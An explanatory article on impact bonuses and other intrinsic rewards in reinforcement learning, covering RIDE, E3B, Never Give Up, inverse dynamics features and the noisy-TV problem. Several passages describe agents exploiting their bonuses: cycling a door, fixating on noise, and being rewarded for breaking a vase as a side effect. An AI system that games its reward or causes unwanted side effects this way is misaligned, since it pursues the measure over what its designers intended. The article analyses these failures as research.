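# Intrinsic rewards that pay agents for changing their environment

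## What it means to pay an agent for changing its surroundings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The designer normally ties the reward to a task, such as reaching the exit of a maze or lifting a block. Some researchers add a second reward, called an impact bonus, that does not depend on the task. The agent earns it for causing a large or rare change in its environment, or simply for being where its actions make a difference. Many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random never finds it, and an agent that experiments with the objects around it has a better chance. Side-effect penalties instead lower an agent's reward when it makes changes that its task did not need.

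Impact bonuses are a kind of intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. A designer can therefore use the same bonus in a maze, in a video game or with a robot arm without describing the task.

### A robot in a corridor

For example, a small robot might start at one end of a corridor. A lamp on the wall changes colour by itself, at random. Further along, a closed door blocks the way to the goal, and a vase beside the path breaks if the robot pushes it. The robot's four actions are move forward, turn, push and open.

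The state is the full situation at one moment: where the robot stands, which colour the lamp shows, whether the door is open and whether the vase is whole. Many agents receive only part of it, such as a camera image. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number and may be zero. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy to get more reward. An episode is one run from the start until the robot reaches the goal or time runs out, after which everything, including the vase, is reset.

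The agent maximises a discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37. As Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) note in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, this amounts to assuming that the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the agent looks about a hundred steps ahead.

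Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This task reward is sparse, meaning the agent almost never receives it by chance. If reaching the goal took one exact sequence of twenty actions, a robot choosing at random among its four actions would hit on that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, the reward in every episode is zero, and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one policy above another. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, saw this in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. The agent that learned from the task reward alone never found the goal in any of their trials. With an added exploration bonus for surprise, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

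The addition is literal. At each step the agent receives

r = task reward + β · b,

where b is the bonus and the weight β sets the exchange rate between the two. If opening the door earns a bonus of 1 and β is 0.1, the robot gains 0.1 for opening the door long before it has ever seen the goal.

Adding a bonus to the task reward also changes what the agent is optimising. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers usually train an agent on the sum but judge it on the task reward alone, so a policy can do well in training and badly at the task. Their bonus never fades with experience. A version of their agent with a single policy, which could not switch the bonus off, averaged −9.4 points at the video game Pong, while the same base algorithm without the bonus reached 20.9. A version that learned 32 policies side by side, one of them with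 the bonus weight β set to 0, averaged 19.6. Performance also depended on the choice of β. On the games where reward is hardest to find, β = 0.3 gave the best average, and both 0.2 and 0.5 did worse.

### Bonuses for rarity and bonuses for surprise

The oldest way to reward exploration is to count visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a bonus of 1/√N(s) is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Raw counts are of little use in large environments, where states rarely recur, so Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced them with a pseudo-count in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. A statistical model assigns a screen probability ρ before a new sighting and ρ′ after it, and the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), which is large when the sighting barely changes the estimate. (For a screen seen once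 in ten, a model that tracks frequencies has ρ = 1/10 and ρ′ = 2/11, and the formula gives 1.) With this bonus, their agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, or RND, which doesn't need the statistical model. One neural network, fixed at random, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on everything the agent has seen, and its error, which is high on unfamiliar observations, becomes the bonus. Both methods reward the agent for arriving somewhere rare, whether or not it caused anything there, so in the corridor, stepping onto a fresh stretch of floor can earn as much as opening the door.

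Curiosity bonuses reward surprise. A forward dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, makes a prediction at each step, and the bonus is the size of its error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) compute the error on an embedding, the list of numbers φ(s) by which a neural network represents a state s, because predicting every pixel of an image is hard and mostly pointless. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, and one version still collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They attribute this to game designers, who tend to place rewards where a player will find something new. Surprise overlaps at first with impact, the size of the change an agent makes, since a door that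 opens for the first time is hard to predict. After a hundred openings, the model predicts the door well and the curiosity bonus is nearly gone, but a bonus for impact remains because opening the door still changes the state.

### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error is a good guide only when it comes from lack of experience. Burda and colleagues, in the paper on random network distillation, list three other sources of error: the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or the model's training may have failed. More experience doesn't remove the error caused by randomness. Even with a perfect model, the expected bonus at a random transition stays equal to the transition's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. The standard example is a television showing white noise, which an agent rewarded for surprise can watch indefinitely and keep receiving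 reward. Leaves moving in a breeze have the same effect in an example from Pathak and colleagues, as does the lamp in the corridor.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and, in the same year, the first remedy for this difficulty, which was to reward a decrease in the error instead of its size. Experiments support the thought experiment. When Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some of the longer runs still ended with the agent reaching the goal consistently.

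This can happen even when nobody has added a television to the environment. In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the game was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random. A curiosity-driven agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because no model could predict whether one more step near the boundary would take it across. Its final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

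RND avoids that trap because its prediction target is a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation. Noise can still defeat it by being new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports that RND gave its highest bonus to a television in a maze where the agent carried the television along and could switch it to a new image of white noise at any time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the television as an agent that learned by pursuing a goal. Success fell only modestly, by about 11% for RND and 8% for the other agent, so the extra time near the television did not cause a proportional loss of success.

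For impact bonuses, it matters whether the agent controls the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates state noise, which is present without the agent causing it, from action-triggered noise, which the agent's actions cause. A bonus that ignores whatever the agent cannot affect will ignore the lamp in the corridor, but if the robot is given a switch for the lamp, its own action causes the random colours. Hou and colleagues tested action-triggered noise on a simulated car by adding a control that replaced the true observation with random numbers. With this noise, the share of possible situations the car reached fell from 90.9% to 12.8% for curiosity computed on features meant to capture only what the agent controls, from 45.5% to 28.0% for RND, and from 76.5% to 67.0% for their own bonus, a modern form of Schmidhuber's remedy. They still describe robust exploration under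 such noise as an open problem.

### What exactly earns the bonus

Impact bonuses differ in what triggers the reward. The most direct ones reward a change that has happened. RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration) rewards the distance between the embeddings of two consecutive states. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) train the embedding with an objective that doesn't encourage it to encode things the agent cannot influence. Otherwise, every flicker of a lamp would count as impact. C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), from Parisi and colleagues, gives larger rewards for changes the agent has rarely produced. Picking up a key earns a large reward, while walking into a wall or trying a locked door without the key earns little because it changes nothing. Parisi and colleagues want the agent to carry this preference into new environments, much as people who have pressed hundreds of doorbells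 are still inclined to press the next one.

Other bonuses reward the ability to cause a change, whether or not the agent uses it. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) considers a robot arm that can move an object on a table only by touching it. The paper's measure, causal action influence, is high when the arm's choice of action affects what happens to the object next. An arm close to the object therefore receives the bonus even while moving away, since a different action would have touched the object. Empowerment, an older idea, extends this from one object to everything the agent can observe. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende,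 2015) describes agents that maximise empowerment as moving towards states from which they can reach the most future states. The robot in the corridor would receive a causal action influence bonus for standing within reach of the door, and it could gain empowerment by opening the door, because it could then reach more places.

Never Give Up and E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses) are borderline members of the family. They reward novelty, like the counting methods, but measure it only in features that the agent controls. In Never Give Up, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the example of a busy city, where an agent could stand still and collect novelty from the passing traffic. To test their method, they built mazes in which every piece of wall took a random colour at every step. Their agent explored these mazes branch by branch, while an RND agent learned only to avoid the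 walls, which ended the episode, because it could already see new colours by stepping back and forth between two squares. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, describe a household robot whose camera takes in trees outside the window, a clock and a television, so that no two images are the same and counting them is meaningless. E3B instead measures how far the current embedding lies from those of earlier states in the same episode. Both methods reward change only indirectly. The robot is rewarded for opening the door because this puts it in a controllable state it has not yet visited in that episode, and it is rewarded for walking to the far end of the corridor for the same reason.

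A bonus that rewards the robot for opening the door may also reward it for breaking the vase, because the robot's own action causes both changes and the bonus does not depend on whether anyone wanted them. The task reward does not correct this, since it depends only on the goal. The robot loses nothing by pushing the vase and may gain β times the bonus.

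## Feature spaces that keep only what the agent can control

An impact bonus needs a measure of how far two states differ, and comparing raw camera images is a poor measure. When the lamp in the corridor changes colour, the light it casts on the walls changes thousands of pixels, while the robot unlatching the door changes perhaps a few dozen around the handle. A bonus proportional to the difference between images would mostly reward the robot for standing near the lamp.

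Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an agent's observations into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). They want an embedding that represents the first two kinds and ignores the third. Nobody could list these things by hand for every environment, so they train a neural network on a side task that should produce the embedding as a by-product.

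### Guessing the action

The side task is to work out which action the agent took from the states before and after it. As the agent acts, it stores triples of state, action and next state. An encoder network turns the two states into embeddings φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}). In a navigation task built on the video game Doom, each state was a stack of four greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, and the embedding was a list of 288 numbers. An inverse dynamics model then takes the two embeddings side by side and gives a probability to each possible action. Its loss is the cross-entropy

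L_inverse = −log p(a_t | φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1})),

where a_t is the action the agent really took. With four actions, a network that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. If it gives the true action 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to lower the average loss. It needs no human labels, since the agent's own record contains the right answer.

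Suppose the robot opens the door just as the lamp turns from red to blue. The door is closed in one image and open in the next, which identifies the action as "open", so an encoder that represents the door lowers the loss. The lamp changes colour whatever the robot does, so encoding its colour would not help predict the action, and the encoder can use its limited capacity for something else.

This is only a tendency, because the loss doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping useless features. The lamp's colour also becomes a clue to the action if the robot's behaviour depends on it, for example if the robot has learned to open the door when the lamp is blue. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. They collect data with a policy that ignores the uncontrollable part of the environment,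 and they limit how much information the encoder can pass on.

The forward dynamics model f behind their curiosity bonus works on these embeddings. Its loss is half the squared distance between prediction and outcome,

L_forward = ½ ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

and the bonus is the same quantity times a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues call the whole arrangement the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and train both models at once, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse loss and 0.2 on the forward loss. The forward loss would not be enough by itself. An encoder that gave every state the same embedding would make prediction perfect and the bonus zero, but the inverse model could then no longer tell one action from another.

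In the Doom task, the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. Starting 270 steps away, the agent with the module reached the vest in every run, even when white noise replaced 40% of each image. An agent whose curiosity came from predicting pixels also solved the task without noise, but did much worse with it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module got a perfect score in 66% of runs. The pixel-predicting agent never succeeded from there, and neither did an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no bonus.

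Any compact embedding might help, so the advantage over pixels doesn't show that the inverse model is responsible. Burda and colleagues tested this by computing curiosity on the features of a network with fixed random weights. Their curious agent beat random play in 75% of Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features, and the inverse-dynamics version won only 55% of the direct comparisons. The random features never change during training, which makes them easier for the forward model to predict, and Atari screens contain little irrelevant detail. In one transfer test, after training on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros., only the learned features helped the agent on a level with a night-time colour scheme.

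### Two bonuses for unfamiliar controllable states

Never Give Up and E3B use an inverse model but drop the forward model's error as a reward, and pay for novelty within the episode instead. (RIDE, from Raileanu and Rocktäschel, also works on embeddings of this kind.)

In Never Give Up, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues store the embedding of every state in a memory that they empty at the start of each episode. At each step, the agent finds the k stored embeddings nearest to the current one and gives each a similarity score

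K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε),

where d is the distance to the stored embedding, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and ε is 0.001. The score is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for an embedding at a typical distance. The episodic bonus is 1/(√ΣK + 0.001), a soft version of the count bonus 1/√N. With ten neighbours at a typical distance, the bonus is about 9.9. If one of the ten is an exact match, the bonus drops to about 1. The agent then multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 5, based on the RND error, which does not reset between episodes. With 32 policies, the agent averaged 8,400 points on the Atari game Pitfall!, on which no earlier method had scored without demonstrations or hand-made features. It crossed 14 rooms before meeting its first reward.

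E3B, from Henaff and colleagues, replaces the search for neighbours with a single matrix. The bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, with C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI,

where φ is the current embedding, the sum runs over the earlier embeddings of the episode, and λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes C invertible from the start. C records how much the episode has already varied in each direction, and its inverse makes the bonus large in directions with little variation. If every state had its own coordinate, the bonus would be 1/(N + λ) for a state visited N times, which is almost exactly a count.

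Suppose the robot's embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 when the door is open, the second is 1 when the vase is broken, and both are otherwise 0. With λ = 0.1, C starts with 0.1 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The robot opens the door, reaches φ = (1, 0) and earns a bonus of 1/0.1 = 10. The first diagonal entry of C rises to 1.1, so the next step with the door open earns 1/1.1, or 0.91. After nine steps with the door open, the entry is 9.1, and another step earns only 0.11. If the robot now breaks the vase, the embedding becomes (1, 1) and the bonus is 1/9.1 + 1/0.1, or about 10.1. If nothing changes on the next step, the bonus falls to 0.91.

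Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeons built on the game NetHack. Each observation includes a clock, so observations rarely repeat and ordinary counts don't work. Counting only the agent's position worked well on tasks about navigating rooms but failed on every task about using objects. Counting the game's text messages had roughly the opposite result. E3B did well on both kinds of task without being told which part of the observation to use, and beat every other method overall. It did significantly worse when the researchers replaced its inverse-model encoder with a fixed random network or with the encoder of the agent's own policy.

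Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two bonuses on the same 16 tasks. They paired the episodic part of Never Give Up with a second bonus for novelty across all of training. The combination beat an agent with no bonus, whose average return was zero, but did considerably worse than the versions with E3B. They note that Wang and colleagues (2023) also found poor results for the Never Give Up bonus on MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors.

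Henaff and colleagues suggest scale as a possible explanation. Never Give Up uses Euclidean distance, so a coordinate with a large range can dominate the others. If an irrelevant number in the embedding swings between −100 and 100 while the door's number goes from 0 to 1, opening the door barely affects the distance. Dividing by the average distance doesn't help, because it scales all coordinates equally. In E3B, C⁻¹ rescales each direction by its own past variation. After nine steps with the irrelevant number at ±100, another such value gives a bonus of only 0.11, while opening the door still gives 10.

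The ranking also depends on the environment. On Montezuma's Revenge, which has the same layout in every episode, E3B did poorly and RND did well. The best encoder for E3B in that game was a fixed random network, so the benefit of inverse-dynamics features on MiniHack did not carry over.

### What a one-step inverse model misses

A model can often guess an agent's action from little more than the agent's position. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses this to locate the agent. Its inverse model divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid and learns which cells to attend to when guessing the action. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the useful cell is the one with the chicken, not those with the cars. The method takes the cell with the most attention as the agent's location, which is usually within one or two cells of the true location,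 and gives a count-based bonus for rarely visited locations. On Montezuma's Revenge, this raised a standard algorithm's score from 13 to 6,635, and a version with a stronger algorithm reached 11,618.

Location alone did not describe the game well enough, so Choi and colleagues also counted the room and the score so far. In the first room, a score of 0 means that the agent still has to fetch the key, and a score of 100 means that it already has it. The score thus indicated a change that the agent had caused but that its location didn't reveal. An ordinary inverse model can also miss changes that the agent causes. If the robot's camera shows its own arm, the arm's movement may be enough to identify "push" and "open", and the encoder can then leave out both the vase and the door.

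One-step inverse models also miss delayed effects, a limitation that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Suppose the door opens three steps after the robot pulls a lever. By then the robot is doing something else, and the door's movement doesn't help predict that action. Encoding the door therefore helps a one-step inverse model no more than encoding the lamp does, even though the robot controls the door.

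The model can also give the same embedding to states that are far apart. Take a ring of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, on which a robot can step clockwise, step back or stay. The encoder can keep only the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3. Each action changes that remainder differently, raising it by one, lowering it by one or leaving it the same, so the remainders before and after a move are enough to identify the action. Squares 1 and 4, on opposite sides of the ring, can therefore share an embedding without raising the loss. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives the general condition that two states can share an embedding whenever no single state leads to both of them in one step. With such an encoder, E3B would give almost no reward for exploring the far half of the ring once the robot had explored the near half.

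Some features matter to the task even though the agent cannot control them. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, point out that a self-driving car cannot navigate safely if its embedding omits the colour of the traffic light. They prove that an embedding can be optimal for inferring which actions the agent took and still lack information needed to choose good ones, even if it must also predict the immediate reward. An inverse model may therefore lose some of the changes that Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep because they affect the agent, even though it cannot control them. This matters less when the embedding is used only to compute a bonus. In E3B the policy has its own network, so it can still learn to stop at a red light even if the bonus does not depend on the light.

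Noise that the agent triggers gets through the filter because the encoder learns to represent features that reveal the agent's actions. A new picture on a television, for example, is the best evidence that the agent changed the channel. The white noise in the Doom experiment didn't depend on the agent's actions, so that test doesn't conflict with the slowdown that Burda and colleagues saw with their television.

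### Looking more than one step ahead

A multi-step inverse model predicts the agent's first action from the current state and a state several steps later. This is enough to separate the squares on the ring. If a robot starts on square 0 and is on square 2 two steps later, its first step must have been clockwise. If it is on square 5 instead, its first step cannot have been clockwise. Squares 2 and 5 have the same remainder when divided by 3, so an encoder that merges them now makes the model's predictions worse.

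Lamb and colleagues built their method, AC-State, on this idea. Among the encoders that guess best, it selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs, which removes leftover features such as the lamp. It recovered the controllable state almost exactly in tests with a robot arm under changing light and a maze shared with other agents. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the strict conditions under which the method is proven to work. The number of controllable states and actions must be finite, each action must have a fixed outcome in the controllable part, and the noise must not depend on the actions. The model's look-ahead must also be at least as long as the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. A television that shows a random picture when the agent presses a button breaks the conditions on noise and fixed outcomes, so the proof doesn't cover it.

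AC-State can fail even in its intended setting. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) constructs a small environment in which the learned states are too coarse to predict where a sequence of moves will end. Adding a forward model that predicts the next embedding fixes this, and the paper proves that the combination is sufficient. Pathak and colleagues had also paired an inverse model with a forward one, but their models covered only one step, and they gave no such proof.

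Work from 2026 uses inverse dynamics mainly in world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that an agent can plan. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) trains a model to recover a whole sequence of actions from the embeddings at the start and end of the sequence, so that the embedding keeps features in which small differences grow over time. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses the inverse loss to divide the embedding into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with the standard loss. With this division, a planner can still read the traffic light's colour from the uncontrollable part, while a bonus could be computed from the controllable part alone. *Sensorimotor World Models* still uses a one-step model, and acknowledges that the existing proofs don't cover its setting of continuous states and actions.

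### Controllable features can be harmful ones

This filter separates what the agent can affect from what it can't, so even a perfect version would not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Both "open" and "push" are easier to identify when the embedding represents the object the robot acted on, so the embedding keeps both the door and the vase and drops the lamp. A better inverse model would only make the embedding represent the vase more reliably.

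## Paying for the size of a change: RIDE

With an embedding that represents mainly what the agent can affect, impact has a simple measure: the distance between the embedding before an action and the embedding after it. RIDE, the bonus of Raileanu and Rocktäschel, rewards this distance. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the bonus is

b = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′),

where the vertical bars stand for Euclidean distance and N(s′) is the episodic count, the number of visits to s′ in the current episode, including this one.

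Suppose again that the robot's embedding has two numbers, one for an open door and one for a broken vase. Opening the door moves the embedding from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a distance of 1. The robot has not been in this state before, so it earns 1. If it then stands still, the embedding doesn't change and the bonus is 0. (E3B would still give a bonus for that step, because it rewards being in an unusual state.) Closing the door is another change of size 1, but this is the robot's second visit to its starting state, so it earns 1/√2, or about 0.71. Breaking the vase earns 1, the same as opening the door.

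### One step of training

At each step, the policy network chooses an action, and the environment returns the next state and a task reward, which is almost always 0. The program adds one to the count of the new state, computes the embeddings of the old and new states, and calculates the bonus. It then multiplies the bonus by β and adds the result to the task reward. After each batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy network to increase this combined reward. It also uses the same steps to train the embedding network together with an inverse and a forward dynamics model, reducing the errors of both models.

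RIDE uses the forward model only to train the embedding. Unlike the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, RIDE's reward does not include the model's error.

The policy has its own network, and the rewards never adjust the embedding. Raileanu and Rocktäschel separate them because the agent could otherwise raise its bonus by spreading the embeddings apart, without changing its behavior. For example, multiplying every embedding by 10 would multiply every bonus by 10. The inverse model would not prevent this, since it could divide its inputs by 10 and guess the actions as well as before. The forward loss would penalize it, however, because the squared errors would grow a hundredfold. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel let the policy and the bonus share one representation, the method didn't work, though they give no figures and don't establish that inflated distances were the cause. Even with separate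 networks, the policy affects the embedding indirectly, because it chooses the actions that the two models learn from.

Since the scale of the embedding has no fixed meaning, β needs tuning. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried seven values and chose 0.1 for some tasks and 0.5 for others, mostly those with larger rooms.

### How far the count discourages cycling

If distance alone set the bonus, the robot could open and close the door indefinitely and earn 1 each time. The count makes this less profitable. In 100 moves between two states, the robot visits each of them 50 times and earns

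2 × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√50) ≈ 25.5

instead of 100. The last moves earn only 0.14 each.

The total still grows without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of moves, so 400 moves earn about 54. Whether cycling is the best choice therefore depends on what else the robot could do. Suppose that walking along the corridor earns 0.2 per step and leads to nothing better. Moving the door earns at least that much per step until the robot has visited each state 25 times, so in a 50-step episode, a robot that learned from the bonus alone would do best to stay at the door.

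### Tests in changing mazes

Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran their main experiments in MiniGrid, with a new layout in every episode. The agent can turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, and open a door or a box. It sees only a small square of tiles in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. The environment gives a reward only at the end of a task. In the MultiRoom tasks, the agent must cross up to twelve rooms to reach a goal in the farthest one. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key in one room to reach an object behind a locked door elsewhere. ObstructedMaze adds boxes that hide the keys and balls that block the doors.

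Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared five agents and trained each one five times with different random seeds. All of them used the IMPALA learning algorithm. One had no bonus, and the other four had RIDE, a count bonus, RND or curiosity. The agent without a bonus learned nothing on any of the tasks. RIDE needed less experience than the other bonuses on every task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. On the hardest tasks, the other agents had received no reward after more than 100 million frames. In a maze of twelve large rooms, the RIDE agent had by then reached the farthest room. The count agent had explored about half of the maze, and the RND and curiosity agents were still in the first two rooms.

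Much of this gap comes from the changing layouts. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel gave ObstructedMaze the same layout in every episode, the count agent, the RND agent and even IMPALA without a bonus solved it too.

To see what each bonus was rewarding, they recorded the average bonus for each kind of action over 100 episodes in a maze of seven small rooms:

| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
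|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Curiosity | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

With RIDE, opening a door earned 2.7 times as much as moving forward and about seven times as much as turning. The other two bonuses were nearly the same for every action, so they gave the agent little reason to prefer opening a door to turning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a related problem with curiosity in MultiRoom. The prediction error kept rewarding rotation, so agents in larger mazes spent more of their time turning. Curiosity clearly helped with three or four rooms, but by six rooms its advantage over an agent with no bonus had almost vanished.

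Opening a door changes the door and reveals part of the room behind it. Both effects can alter the embedding and may contribute to the door's high bonus, but the averages don't separate them. An agent could therefore receive a large RIDE bonus partly by changing what it sees, without changing much in the environment.

RIDE's bonus also lasted longer. In the maze of twelve rooms, the average bonus from counts, RND and curiosity fell to very low values early in training, while RIDE's was still higher after 100 million frames.

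In another test, Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the task reward and trained the agents for 50 million frames in mazes of ten rooms, with at most 200 steps per episode. When the maze was always the same, the RIDE agent reached the tenth room, the count and RND agents the ninth, and the curiosity agent the sixth. When the maze changed in every episode, the RIDE agent still explored all ten rooms, but the count agent reached only the fourth, the RND agent the third, and the curiosity agent the second.

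A noisy-TV test added a ball that took on a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action. The curiosity agent did worse because the ball attracted it, and the count agent needed longer to learn. RIDE still learned the task, even though the agent triggers the noise and an inverse model therefore has a reason to represent the ball's colour. Its visit count probably helps. Objects in MiniGrid have only six possible colours, so an agent that stays in one place soon sees the same views again and earns less for them. A screen of white noise would be a harder test because it would produce a new view every time.

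### Which parts of the bonus matter

Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents with parts of RIDE missing. An agent rewarded only with the count term, 1/√N(s′), solved none of the tasks. An agent rewarded only with the distance solved the easier tasks, though more slowly than with full RIDE, and failed on the hardest. After training in the twelve-room maze, this second agent went back and forth between two states whose embeddings were far apart. It never visited more than about ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for full RIDE.

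On easier tasks, the distance-only agent could sometimes escape such a loop because IMPALA includes an entropy term, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. Without that term, the agent settled on a poor policy or failed completely. An agent that used raw observations instead of embeddings also failed on every task.

In their first paper on E3B, Henaff and colleagues repeated the test with the original code but without the episodic count. RIDE then failed to learn in most of the mazes and learned much more slowly in ObstructedMaze. They found that two other methods also depend on an episodic count. One is NovelD, which rewards the agent when the RND error rises from one state to the next, but only on the first visit to a state in each episode.

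Some of RIDE's lead over the other bonuses in changing mazes may come from resetting its counts every episode rather than from rewarding impact. The count, RND and curiosity bonuses depend on everything the agent has experienced in training. Henaff and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in 2023 with agents that had to cross six rooms with walls of lava, counting only the agent's position. With a single map, a count over all of training gave an average reward of 0.99. The average fell to 0.23 with five maps, 0.02 with ten, and 0.00 when every episode had a new map. With such a count, an agent that has often visited the top left corner in earlier mazes gets little bonus for going there in a new one, though the goal may be there. A bonus for the first visit to each position in an episode gave an average reward of 0.83 with one map and 0.87 with a new map every time.

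The count-only agent's failure, which seems to argue against this, depends on the form of the count. In the lava rooms, Henaff and colleagues found that a 1/√N bonus did worse than rewarding only the first visit. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a first-visit bonus with no impact term and got relatively good results on a version of ObstructedMaze, although NovelD did much better. RIDE's distance and count depend on each other, but a different episodic count can be useful without a measure of impact.

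### Weaker results outside the main mazes

In the first level of Super Mario Bros., RIDE showed no advantage over the other agents. All of them, including IMPALA with no bonus, learned similarly good policies within a million frames, so Raileanu and Rocktäschel concluded that the level was easier than earlier work had assumed. In the Doom task where the agent looks for a vest, RIDE did as well as curiosity, while the count, RND and no-bonus agents failed. Henaff and colleagues later confirmed that RIDE, curiosity and E3B can all solve this task, though they found RIDE and curiosity quite sensitive to the weights of the inverse and forward losses. The Doom map is the same in every episode, and the agent can only move or stand still. Success in this task is therefore evidence that RIDE helps with navigation, but little evidence about whether it helps agents interact with objects.

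Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents in mazes with four colours of walls and goals, then tested them with two new colours. This test also produced a tie, with the RIDE and count agents both averaging 0.77, just ahead of RND at 0.76 and curiosity at 0.73.

Even the preference for objects is less clear in ObstructedMaze, the task with the most objects. RIDE's average bonus there was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or ball, and 0.0003 for other actions. RND gave 0.0034 for opening a door and 0.0025 for other actions, a ratio of 1.36. RIDE's ratio looks higher, at 1.67, but its averages have only one significant digit, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.2. The figures don't show that RIDE favoured doors more strongly than RND did in this maze, even though the RIDE agent learned the task and the RND agent did not.

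### When no state occurs twice

RIDE measures distance in the embedding, which should leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, while the original MiniGrid version counts visits using the full observation. A lamp that changes colour by itself therefore adds nothing to the distance but makes otherwise identical states count as new. If the lamp in the corridor showed a slightly different shade at every step, N(s′) would always be 1, and opening and closing the door 100 times would earn the full 100 again.

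This happens in MiniHack because its observations include a clock. The count is always 1, so the bonus is just the distance, which is the version that sent the agent back and forth between two states. Henaff and colleagues tried to repair RIDE by counting only the agent's position, or only the game's text messages. They tested both versions on a navigation task and on a task about using a magical horn, with six values of β and three random seeds. None of the runs earned a positive reward. The same repairs did help NovelD, each on one of the two kinds of task, so the clock probably isn't RIDE's only problem in MiniHack.

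Another problem that Henaff and colleagues observed may contribute. With all 78 of the game's actions available, E3B agents and NovelD agents that counted messages learned to try one pointless action after another. For example, trying to pay an absent shopkeeper produces a new message but leaves the game unchanged. The researchers suspect that the inverse model keeps these messages because they identify the action. If so, the messages would also increase the distance that RIDE rewards. For the tasks about using objects, the researchers removed all actions that the task did not need, which requires knowing the task in advance.

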